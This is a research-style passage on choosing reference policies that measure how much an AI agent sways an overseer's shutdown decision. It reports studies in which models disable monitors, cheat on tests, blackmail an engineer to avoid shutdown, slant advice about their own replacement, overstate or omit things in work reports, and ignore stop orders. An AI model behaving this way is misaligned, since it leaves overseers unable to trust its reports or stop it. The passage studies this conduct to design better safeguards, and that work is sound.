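That phrase is hard to apply to a particular crash, so the regulation's guidance includes two computer models of such a driver. They cover three events: another car cuts into the lane, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle, or the car ahead slows down. Such a model needs parameters for when the driver would notice the danger and how they would react, such as how far a neighbouring car must move sideways before it counts as changing lanes, and how soon braking begins.

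The models sort crashes into preventable and unpreventable ones. If the model driver would have avoided the collision from the same starting position, the automated system must avoid it too. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that if the model driver would have crashed anyway, the system only has to make the crash less severe. The comparison is made separately for each situation and is one-sided, so a system incurs no penalty for avoiding a crash the model driver would have had.

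Several features of the problem made it possible to specify such a reference. The regulation restricts these systems to roads with controlled access and a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The models cover only three events, which engineers can describe with speeds, distances and times, and everyone agrees on what counts as a collision. By contrast, an overseer's reaction to a status report is much harder to model, and people often disagree about whether a report was misleading.

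Even in these favourable conditions, the models may be poor copies of the driver they represent. When researchers ran both models through 38 near-crashes from a study of everyday driving, the models behaved rather differently from the human drivers, and one model generally braked later than the humans did. A reference that brakes too late crashes more often, so more collisions count as unpreventable and the automated car is held to a lower standard. Researchers could find this error because the regulation specifies the models in full, which is a strong argument for scripted references.

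### Imitated people and random policies

Designers could also record how trusted engineers write status reports and train a program to imitate them. This is appealing because asking what a conscientious colleague would have written is close to the question people care about. The program would also handle more situations than a template could.

A common way to train such a program is behavioural cloning, which rewards it for matching the person's choices. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, point out that this method doesn't distinguish important choices from unimportant ones. A program could match an engineer's wording on 99 routine lines and leave out the line about refunds. The copy may also differ from the person in other ways, so it needs its own tests however trustworthy the person is. Designers should also finish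 recording examples before the agent starts work, or the agent could influence the people supplying them.

A random policy is much simpler, because designers know the probability of every action and the policy never changes. Farquhar and colleagues used one in their simulation of a content recommender. Their reference policy chose among ten types of article with equal probability, and they calculated how users' preferences would have changed under it. Scoring the recommender with those preferences led to slightly less preference drift than either of the two simpler baselines they tried.

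The choice made sense there because every type of article was an acceptable recommendation. A coding agent that typed random characters would produce neither code nor a report, and the engineer would almost always stop it. Choosing randomly among several acceptable report templates would work better, but someone would first have to decide which are acceptable.

### A second sample from the agent's own policy

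The method that Uesato and colleagues propose, decoupled approval, uses the agent's own policy as the reference. They designed it for agents that learn from a supervisor's approval and can also tamper with that approval. At each step, training works like this:

1. The agent draws two actions from its policy, independently of each other.
2. It carries out one of them.
3. It asks the supervisor to rate the other.
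4. It learns only from that rating.

Suppose the engineer would honestly give a plain report 6 points and a soothing one 4. Reading a soothing report puts the engineer in a good mood, which adds 5 points to whatever they rate next. The agent currently writes each kind of report half the time.

| | Plain report | Soothing report |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's honest rating | 6 | 4 |
| Recorded rating if the engineer rates the report just sent | 6 | 9 |
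| Average recorded rating if the engineer rates a separately drawn report | 8.5 | 6.5 |

Ordinary training favours the soothing report, but with separate draws, the good mood is equally likely to raise the rating of either report, so the plain one keeps its 2-point lead.

The proof for one version of the method follows the same reasoning. Let *k* be the action the supervisor rates, δ(*s*, *k*) the honest rating in situation *s*, and *c* the amount that tampering adds. The average training update is

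E[(δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k* | *s*)] = E[δ(*s*, *k*) ∇log π(*k* | *s*)] + E[*c*] · E[∇log π(*k* | *s*)]

Here ∇log π(*k* | *s*) is the change to the policy that makes *k* more likely. It averages to zero over the actions the policy might choose, so the term containing *c* disappears. The expression splits this way only because the agent draws *k* separately from the action that caused the tampering.

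Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could move. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent corrupted its feedback in 78% of episodes. An agent that learned from approval of its own actions did so in 18%, and decoupling reduced this to 6%. An agent trained on the true rewards, which it couldn't corrupt, also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. The approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task well, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would work with human supervisors.

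The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, since some actions specifically raise their own ratings. For example, a status report might include an argument that good status reports are reassuring. The engineer might then give higher ratings to reassuring reports but not to plain ones.

Farquhar and colleagues classify decoupled approval as a policy baseline in which the reference is the agent's current policy. This baseline can't measure interference, because comparing the agent with itself gives an added influence of P(stop | agent) − P(stop | agent), which is zero however manipulative the agent is. The reference also changes whenever training changes the agent. Decoupled approval may still be a good way to remove one reward for manipulation during training, but designers would need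 a separate reference to check the result.

### What would have happened under a safe policy

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent whose user can correct its reward function, the rule that decides how many points it gets. The agent may be able to avoid the correction or edit the reward function. In one of the paper's solutions, the agent maximises a counterfactual reward function, which is the one the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy.

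A small grid world with rocks and diamonds illustrates this. The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also reach squares that let it change the rewards directly. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by making both rocks and diamonds valuable and collecting everything.

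The safe policy in this example is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that the user would have chosen diamonds if it had followed this policy. It therefore collects diamonds and gains nothing by editing the rewards.

This safe policy never collects a diamond, but it still works as a reference because the user's correction doesn't depend on how many diamonds anyone has collected. The engineer's shutdown decision does depend on the coding agent's work, so an agent that did no work and only waited for the engineer would be a poor reference. How capable a reference policy must be therefore depends on what the overseer bases the decision on.

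The method also requires a good prediction of how the user would react. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent can learn to predict this if the user reacts the same way in the real and hypothetical cases. Even then, the agent may have reason to gather more information about what the user would have chosen, and in an extreme case it could forcefully interrogate them.

A more serious drawback for shutdown is that the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Suppose the coding agent deletes a table of customer records, and the engineer orders it to stop. The reference policy would never have deleted the table, so the prediction is that the engineer gives no such order. An agent guided only by the prediction would carry on working. Designers can avoid this by using the predicted decision only to score the agent's influence, and separately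 requiring the agent to obey the real decision. As a related safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest designing the agent not to resist changes to the prediction process, so that the user could switch that process off if it caused trouble.

### A policy that can refuse updates at no cost

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses as the reference the policy that would be best for the agent's original goal if the agent could refuse any update to that goal without penalty. Hudson counts shutdown as a kind of update. This choice of reference seems unsafe at first.

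The idea is that an agent that can refuse without penalty has no reason to try to prevent people from asking, so any action it still takes must be useful for the task. Hudson's method rewards the real agent for taking those same actions and adds a bonus for accepting updates.

Each action now has two parts: a base action, such as writing a particular report, and a decision to refuse or accept any update that comes through a designated channel. The reward is

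R_C(*s*, *a*ᵢ, *s*′) = Q_G(*s*, *a*₀) + δ · 1(*i* = 1)

In this formula, *s* is the current situation, *s*′ is the next one, and *a*ᵢ is the base action *a* combined with the decision *i*, where 0 means refuse and 1 means accept. Q_G(*s*, *a*₀) is the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent would expect under its original goal G if it took the base action, refused updates and kept pursuing G. The last term adds a positive bonus δ if the agent accepts. The agent maximises only this immediate reward, which it receives after choosing the action but before carrying it out, so nothing that happens afterwards can change the reward.

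With the running example's numbers, shutdown worth nothing to the agent and a bonus of 1 point, the method gives these rewards:

| Report | Original goal, accepting a stop | Original goal, refusing a stop | New reward, accepting a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Reassuring | 8.55 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Alarming | 1.9 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The new reward for refusing is the same as in the middle column, so the agent does best by writing a plain report and accepting a stop. Under the original goal, though, an agent that had to accept a stop would have done better by writing the reassuring report.

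### Which actions carry over from the original goal

Hudson's method keeps a base action if it is the best one for the original goal when refusing has no downside for the agent. It excludes actions that have a downside and help only by preventing a stop. It keeps everything else that served the original goal, including some actions that influence the shutdown decision. For example, the agent can still choose a reassuring report over a plain one if the reassuring report also saves time. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect, and that the method doesn't strictly discourage preventing updates in ways that have no downside for the agent. Designers should therefore ensure that disrupting the update channel has at least a slight downside for the agent.

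Hudson tested this on three language models by giving them programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. They disabled the monitor in 73.4% of cases when their instructions also said they could, but the rate fell to 1.0% when the instructions gave them the transformed goal. They still cheated on 92.2% of tasks, because cheating was the best way to achieve the original goal of passing the tests.

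Hudson also trained agents in a grid world where the route to the target crossed squares that usually triggered a shutdown request. With both request channels active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown through the designated channel in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the maximum possible because a request came only 90% of the time. A standard agent accepted in 6% of runs. An agent that could not refuse never accepted, and in most runs it pressed a button along the way that blocked the requests.

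These experiments come close to a direct test of a reference policy for shutdown. But Hudson used the hypothetical policy to set the agent's reward, and didn't compare how often overseers would have stopped that policy and the agent. The language models also received the new goal only as an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how training on that goal would affect them.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal loses no performance before the first update request arrives. The proof assumes that an action leads to the same outcomes under either goal, except that the goals may differ in whether updates take effect. People might break this condition by treating an agent differently once they know it accepts updates, though Hudson expects they would usually be more cooperative. The proof also assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival.

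Like utility indifference, Q_G gives the agent no credit for preparing for shutdown, such as by leaving the payment system in a state that someone else could take over. This is because Q_G assumes that the agent refuses every update. Hudson replies that designers can include safe shutdown and keeping people informed in the original goal. They would probably have to reward such preparations directly. An extension of the method discourages the agent from creating programs that resist updates, but it assumes that designers already know which actions would create them.

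Hudson's reference is at least as capable as the agent, which solves the problem of ability. But the reference policy has never run, so nobody can observe its behavior or check its record. For complex tasks, Hudson proposes training part of the agent's own neural network to predict Q_G, and designers would have to trust those predictions.

### Comparing the candidates

For the coding agent, the best starting point is probably a script that writes only the report. Designers could use last year's agent for situations the script can't handle, as long as they decide beforehand which situations those are. An agent with more varied work would soon face tasks the script doesn't cover, so an earlier system or a base model with a fixed prompt would be more practical, although designers would know less about how it behaves.

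| Candidate | Can designers run it? | Does it stay fixed? | Do they know how it behaves? | Can it do enough of the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes, after choosing a prompt and tools | Yes, if they freeze those choices | Only from test runs | Perhaps the report, less often the whole job |
| Earlier deployed system | Yes, if they have kept it working | Yes, if they freeze it | Yes, on its older tasks | Depends on how much the task has changed |
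| Scripted controller | Yes, where its rules apply | Yes | Yes, from reading the rules | Only if the task is narrow |
| Imitated person | Yes | Yes, once training ends | Partly, because the copy may differ from the person | Often, in situations like the recorded ones |
| Random policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Second sample from the agent's policy | Yes | No | No better than the agent | Yes |
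| Going to the user and waiting | Yes, or by prediction | Yes | Yes | Only if the overseer's decision doesn't depend on the work |
| Best policy with free refusal | Only by prediction | Its definition does, but the predictions change | No | Yes |

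## What the reference policy itself does to overseers

Every candidate reference policy itself affects the shutdown decision in some way, as the template script does by printing failing tests in grey type. This effect is the reference policy's inherited influence. The comparison treats it as normal, so a non-interference constraint does not protect against it.

### Inherited and added influence

To measure inherited influence, designers need to know what the engineer would do without the reference policy's reports. Suppose experimenters plant a serious flaw in the payment code and show the engineer a neutral log, a plain list of what the program did and how each test ended. (Deciding what makes a log neutral is difficult.) The engineer stops 60 of 100 flawed runs after reading the log, 30 after reading the reference policy's reports, and 12 after reading the agent's.

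The agent's total influence is the difference between its stop rate and the log's, and it splits into two parts:

P(stop | agent) − P(stop | log) = [P(stop | reference) − P(stop | log)] + [P(stop | agent) − P(stop | reference)]

The first bracket is the inherited influence and the second is the added influence. In the example, these are −30 and −18 points, which add up to −48. The agent's reports prevent 48 stops per 100 flawed runs, but only 18 of them count toward the constraint. The agent passes if the tolerance is 20 points, even though the engineer stops only a fifth as many flawed runs as they would after reading the log.

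Now suppose that a second agent writes honest reports, which work as well as the log.

| What the engineer reads | Stops in 100 flawed runs | Total influence | Inherited influence | Added influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading agent's reports | 12 | −48 | −30 | −18 |
| Reference policy's reports | 30 | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| Honest agent's reports | 60 | 0 | −30 | +30 |

A two-sided comparison penalizes the honest agent 30 points and the misleading agent 18, so the worse agent gets the better score. A one-sided comparison ranks them correctly, with penalties of 0 and 18, but still makes the misleading agent look much less harmful than it is.

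### The incentive to match the reference's result

If designers train an agent with a two-sided penalty, the agent can learn to mislead people because of inherited influence. The honest agent's reports lead to 60 stops, but the penalty is lowest at 30 stops, so the agent can reduce its penalty by adding a soothing paragraph or moving the failed tests to the end of the report. The penalty alone gives it a reason to calm the engineer down, even if it gains nothing from staying on.

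Researchers who study side effects call this offsetting. In a standard example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent also gets a penalty for any difference from what would have happened without it, the agent may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues avoids this incentive, because the agent's report doesn't affect the shutdown probability used in its score. But inherited influence causes a different problem. If the score uses a prediction of what the engineer would decide after reading the reference policy's report, the agent plans for a 30% chance of being stopped in a flawed run. If it then reports honestly, the real chance is 60%, so it will probably put too little effort into leaving code that someone else could take over.

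Inherited influence can also be positive. A reference that only has to write the report may still write one that nobody can follow. Suppose the engineer stops 80 of 100 flawed runs after reading such reports, because they can't tell what state the code is in. The honest agent, with 60 stops, has an added influence of −20 points and fails a one-sided test with a tolerance of 10 points. It could pass by making its own reports more confusing. The distortion may be larger in sound runs, since a clear report gives the engineer good reason to leave the agent running.

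### Random recommenders also change people

A policy can have inherited influence without having a goal, as simulations of content recommenders show. In a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, users' preferences drifted even when a system that learned nothing chose the articles at random. The drift was larger under the trained systems, which had learned to show people the same topics repeatedly.

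Users' preferences drift under the random recommender because the simulation assumes that seeing a topic makes people like it more, so we can't infer from it how much random articles would change real readers. But status reports could easily change the people who read them. An engineer who reads a hundred template reports, with nothing going wrong after any of them, may start to skim, even if the template's programmers never meant to reassure anyone.

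Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, counted the preference changes that occur under the random recommender as safe. They wanted to know how people's preferences would develop if people knew about all the available content and had full control over what they saw. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers approximated this with random recommendations, which at least remove the system's control over what people see. They called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

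In the simulation, a user's preference is a direction on a circle. Users in one region choose more predictably than others, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving people there. A system trained to maximise engagement over a series of recommendations drove users' preferences to a single spot. A system trained to maximise engagement only at the next step had a weaker effect of the same kind. Under the random recommender, which gave the "natural" result, preferences stayed more spread out but still drifted, towards the opposite region.

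The researchers gave each system three scores: how engaging its recommendations were for users' current preferences, and how engaging they would have been for users' original preferences and for the preferences users would have developed under the random recommender. They then trained new versions of both systems to maximise the sum of the three scores, which penalises a system for changing users' tastes.

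| System | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under the random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced the long-term system's engagement by about 30%, but its recommendations suited both the users' original preferences and their "natural" ones. The unpenalised system's recommendations had slightly negative value by both standards. The penalised system predictably has the highest sum, because the researchers trained it on that sum. The useful finding is that comparison with a reference can restrain a system that would otherwise change people a great deal, with a moderate loss of engagement.

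These scores use the true rules by which the simulated users changed, which the designers of a real system wouldn't know. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a neural network to predict users' preferences from records of what they had seen and chosen. Its estimates correctly ranked the penalised long-term system above the unpenalised one, but they gave the unpenalised system a score of 2.05 for preferences under the random recommender, when the true score was −1.09. An agent's designers could make a similar mistake with a simulated engineer and conclude that a manipulative agent was fairly harmless.

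The researchers cautioned that any list of safe changes is unlikely to be complete, so the method will penalise some harmless systems. Used alone, the score based on original preferences would reward a recommender for keeping people's tastes fixed, which they didn't want. They also chose a setting where the long-term system could gain from manipulation, and they expect real people to change in more complicated ways. Their method stays close to changes they trust in the hope that "things shouldn't go too bad". For shutdown, how reassuring this is depends on how much influence the trusted policy itself has on overseers.

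### What base models bring to the comparison

Tests suggest that a base model's behaviour depends heavily on what its training text says about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two actions to choose from. One action was safe, and the other, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would help with many harmful goals.

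| Training text | Harmful choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the 45% for ordinary text may partly reflect a small model that didn't understand the questions. The differences between the versions are stronger evidence. Documents about well-behaved AI made up about 1% of the training text, but they cut harmful choices by 36 percentage points in matching scenarios and 34 in the others. The versions' average scores on standard tests of general ability differed by at most 4 points. Two similarly capable base models could therefore set very different baselines for the same agent.

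Some of the difference remained after the researchers trained all four models to act as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text alone made harmful choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one also trained on text about well-behaved AI. This matters when the reference policy is the agent's own base model, because any tendency the two share cancels out. The added influence can then be close to zero even if both push overseers away from shutdown.

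Researchers at Anthropic found similar effects in a fictional scenario where an AI model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and can try to change that decision directly by blackmailing him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what its original training text led it to expect of AI systems and treats the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story". In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related sabotage test when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

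They then trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. This supports their explanation and shows that a model can have strong inherited influence in dramatic situations even if no one rewarded it for staying on.

Designers can reduce this risk by limiting what the reference policy can do. A base model that sees only a test log and can only write the next few lines of a report has no private e-mails to use as leverage, though it can still play down a failure.

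### Advice from systems that face replacement

An earlier deployed system has had more safety training than a base model, but its advice may still favour keeping it in use. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another. The proposed replacement always had the better average test score, by up to 5 percentage points. Each model saw the same scores twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement.

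The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, but recommended the upgrade when it was the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before answering. When they were the system in use, models often mentioned costs of switching that weren't in the scenario, but they dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement.

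Some of these reversals may be role-play. A model cast as the replacement may argue for the upgrade as a salesperson would, without any tendency to preserve itself. This distinction matters less for choosing a reference policy, because the company gets slanted advice either way. Designers might now choose models like the ones in this test as a trusted predecessor. If GPT-5.2 were the reference policy for advice about replacement, a new agent could slant its advice just as often, and the comparison would show no added influence.

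The bias was strongest when the new system was only slightly better. Decisions about stopping a coding agent may follow the same pattern. An engineer who sees that every payment is failing will stop the agent whatever its report says, but when three refund tests fail out of 215, the report's wording could determine whether the engineer stops it. Designers should therefore include many borderline cases when they test a reference policy, since testing only obvious disasters could understate its influence.

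Letting a model reason for longer usually reduced the bias. Qwen3-8B reversed its advice in 85.6% of scenarios with reasoning off and 41.6% with it on. Reasoning is therefore one of the settings that designers need to freeze.

### What coding agents leave out of their reports

Advice about replacement is rare compared with ordinary status reports, which the engineer in the running example reads. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the record of what the agents had done. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support.

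The researchers also studied 339 inaccurate claims that agents admitted to after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent overstated its success. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy service was still running the old code. Another passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent its work to the wrong place, so the requested change was still missing. The tests had passed and the service was healthy, so someone checking quickly could easily have accepted both reports. Because users noticed all of these claims, they may not be typical of inaccurate claims in general.

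*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found errors in the same direction. The record contradicted nine final reports, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or only partial success. This small sample suggests that coding agents are more reliable when they admit a shortfall than when they claim the work is complete.

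A report can also mislead by leaving things out. For *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents work on 37 software problems and wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened, such as which attempts had failed and what risks remained. A separate language model answered them from different material.

| What the reader saw | Share of questions answered correctly |
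|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown on the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record of the work | 92.7% |

The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when the researchers asked them, so they usually had the information and didn't pass it on. In one case, an agent found that changing a password could, under certain conditions, cause a server error for a user logged in on another device. A reader who saw only its reports couldn't work out what those conditions were.

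The reports left out some details that a supervisor doesn't need, such as every file name, but they also left out useful information. When two other language models picked out the questions that would help someone supervise the work, readers of the reports answered only 55% of them correctly, compared with 91% for readers of the full record. More than half of the gap came from things that the reports mentioned without enough detail. Rewriting the reports at about the same length raised the share of correct answers by roughly 8 points, so length wasn't the whole explanation. The rewriter had access to the full record, so this shows that better reports of that length are possible, but not that agents would write them unprompted.

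The closest evidence about decisions comes from a small simulation in the same paper, in which a language model, rather than a human, acted as the supervisor and wrote the next instruction to the agent. Xu and colleagues gave it either a fact that the reports had failed to convey or one that it could already have found in them. The missing fact changed the instruction 18.9 percentage points more often, though there was less evidence that the new instruction used that fact. The result makes it more plausible that omissions affect shutdown decisions, but it doesn't show how often.

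Reports written during a task may be worse than those written at the end. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes one system that reported its progress as required 97.4% of the time once the work was finished, but only 8.2% of the time at checkpoints. This was the most extreme case, but most of the other systems also showed a clear gap. Engineers usually have to decide whether to stop an agent before it finishes, so a reference policy with an excellent record of final reports could still have a large inherited influence when they make that decision.

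Such reports could affect the baseline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that last year's agent hides the flaw in 40 of 100 flawed runs and reports it properly in the other 60. The engineer stops 60% of the runs with proper reports and 10% of the others, which gives 36 + 4 = 40 stops. The neutral log would have led to 60 stops, so the old agent's inherited influence is −20 percentage points. A new agent that hid flaws equally often would have an added influence of zero.

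### How current models respond to a stop order

If designers compare how often each system actually shuts down, as well as how often the engineer decides to stop it, the baseline also includes the reference policy's disobedience. The ShutdownMod tests that Biyani and colleagues published in October 2026 provide the broadest measurements of this. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands. The models could check who had sent a signed request, but not who had sent an unsigned one.

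| Model | Failed to stop, signed request | Failed to stop, unsigned request | Stopped for a planted false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

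Suppose Qwen is the reference policy and engineers send it unsigned orders to stop in 60 of 100 flawed runs. At the rate in the table, Qwen would obey about 32 of them. A new agent that obeyed 40 would look better than the reference even though it ignored 20. This is a good reason to keep the absolute standard for obedience.

Gemini would bring the opposite problem, because it stopped for most of the false requests. If the test flagged any new agent that shut down less often than Gemini, an agent that correctly ignored false requests would appear to be resisting shutdown. Fable 5 obeyed every signed request on these tasks and stopped for only one false request, but it ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests when they were unsigned. How well it served as a reference would therefore depend on whether the company signs its stop orders.

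The failure rate also varies with the stage of the work. Qwen failed to stop for 21.6% of signed requests near the beginning of a Terminal-Bench task and 2.9% near the end, mainly because it treated fewer of the later requests as suspicious. On another set of tasks, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6% near the beginning to 6.1% near the end.

An engineer might not notice some of these failures. Across two sets of tasks, the model failed to stop for unsigned requests 502 times, and in 77% of those cases it kept working without refusing or asking for more time. In recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came even after the model had checked a signature and confirmed that the request was genuine.

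Failure rates can be far higher when a model has the means to interfere with the shutdown mechanism. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some models interfered up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly instructed not to. Small changes to the wording and position of that instruction made a considerable difference, which is another reason to test a reference policy with the exact setup designers plan to use.

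All of these tests begin with an order or a shutdown mechanism already in place, so an obedient reference policy can still have a large inherited influence. A model that reports flaws clearly and one that hides them would get the same score on ShutdownMod if both stop when asked.

### Testing the reference before using it

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of inherited influence on human shutdown decisions, so designers would have to test their own candidate reference policy. They could show one group of engineers the neutral log and another group the reference policy's reports on the same flawed runs. If the first group stopped 60 of 100 runs and the second stopped 30, the inherited influence would be −30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. A test of this size could reveal a serious problem but couldn't rule out a small one.

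Designers can also check old reports for false claims without involving engineers. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, compared with 60% when they just asked the same language model to look for such claims. This kind of check can help designers reject a bad candidate quickly. It reveals little about whether a report misleads through emphasis, because every sentence in a misleading report may be true.

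If the test reveals a problem, designers may be able to fix the reference. Suppose they change the template script so that it lists failed tests in the first line, and engineers now stop 55 of 100 flawed runs after reading its reports. The inherited influence falls from −30 to −5 points. The honest agent's added influence becomes +5 and the misleading agent's becomes −43, so even a two-sided comparison now ranks them correctly.

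A script is easy to change in this way, but retraining an old agent or a base model could also change other behaviour and would make its earlier record less useful. In either case, the designers are adjusting the reference until it matches the log, so the log is the real standard of proper influence.

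## Whether the choice of reference is circular

If designers need a neutral log to find out whether a reference policy is acceptable, it is fair to ask what the reference policy adds. Someone also had to decide that the log was neutral. The objection runs as follows:

1. A non-interference constraint should forbid improper influence on the shutdown decision and allow the rest.
2. With a reference policy, designers count influence as improper when it differs from the reference policy's influence by more than the tolerance.
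3. This sorts influence correctly only if the reference policy's own influence is proper.
4. The comparison can't establish that, because the reference policy compared with itself always has an added influence of zero.
5. Designers therefore need another standard of proper influence. If they have one, they could apply it directly to the agent. If they don't, they have no way to choose the reference.

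Checking the reference against an older reference only postpones the problem, since someone then has to vouch for the older one.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, face the same choice when trying to limit how far an AI system may shift a person's preferences from how they would develop under a reference policy. They leave the choice of policy open and treat it as one of the framework's normative commitments. Minimal intervention may be the right comparison in some settings, while teaching software might be compared with a human tutor. They add that "no intervention" is a poor standard when people's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction or discrimination.

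*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example which suggests that no formula could choose the reference policy for the designers. An AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Before he has seen any, Bob never wants to see them, but once they have persuaded him, he always wants more. Most people would call this influence bad. But the same mathematics could describe a system that gets a reluctant person to enjoy exercise, which many people would welcome, so the judgement about whether an influence is good has to come from outside the mathematical model.

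### When the reference has shaped its own judges

The objection also applies to influence that built up in the past. Suppose the company wants to use last year's coding agent as the reference and asks the engineers who read its reports for 400 nights whether the reports were fair. Over the year, those engineers learned to skim the last paragraph, where the failures usually were, and came to see three failing refund tests as ordinary. They reply in good faith that the reports were clear and nobody misled them. Their approval is partly a result of the agent's past influence on them, which is what the company wants to check.

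Bob's case has the same structure. If designers train a system on the preferences Bob has after his conversion, it will keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodically retraining the system on his latest preferences may not help, because he may ask for the same thing again.

The engineers' judgment still matters, though, because they also know the old agent's real weaknesses, which a newcomer would miss. The company could show reports on planted flaws to the experienced engineers and to people who have never worked with the agent. If the experienced engineers stop 70 of 100 flawed runs and the newcomers stop 45, the engineers have probably learned from experience to read the reports well. If the engineers stop only 25, experience has probably made them complacent, provided the newcomers aren't stopping runs indiscriminately, including sound ones.

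This test doesn't fully remove the old agent's influence, because someone has to decide which planted flaws are serious enough to justify a stop. Engineers who now think failing refund tests are normal would leave them out. It would be better to have the people responsible for lost refunds choose the flaws.

### Judging something simpler than the agent

One reply to the circularity objection is that the reference may be much easier to judge than the agent. To choose a reference, designers only need to judge one policy correctly, which doesn't require a general theory of proper influence. People can often agree that a particular report is fair without agreeing on what fairness is.

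This reply works best for the template script, which can't invent an argument to suit a tired engineer. An older agent is harder to inspect, but if it is also weaker, it probably has fewer ways to influence people, so designers have fewer kinds of influence to check for.

However, simple policies can still have improper influence. The script that prints "0 failed" when the tests never ran is easy to understand and badly misleading. Designers also can't learn how engineers react to grey type by reading the code. Designers therefore still have to make the judgement in step 5, although the reply makes it easier.

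### Describing what would happen anyway

Another reply is that a baseline needs nobody's approval, because it only describes what would happen anyway. But what would happen anyway is sometimes clearly bad, as in Victoria Krakovna's driving example, where doing nothing means hitting a pedestrian. In other cases, the default is fine. In a 2020 comment on Krakovna's post about baselines, Adam Shimi asked whether researchers should give the baseline a value, so that an agent could depart freely from a bad default but would be penalized for disturbing a good one.

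Krakovna replied that researchers use a baseline, good or bad, to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. Penalizing the agent for those effects would give it a reason to interfere with events it had no part in. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each new environment, which this line of research tries to avoid. Shimi still felt that killing someone by doing nothing was different from sparing them by doing nothing. Krakovna traced this partly to the word "killing". She argued that if the agent isn't deployed and someone dies, the agent isn't responsible for the death. Alexander Turner also asked, "how do you know what should happen?"

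Krakovna's answer is right about cause and effect. If the company would otherwise have kept running last year's agent, comparing the new agent with it shows what the upgrade changed. This comparison isn't circular, because it doesn't require anyone to approve of the old agent.

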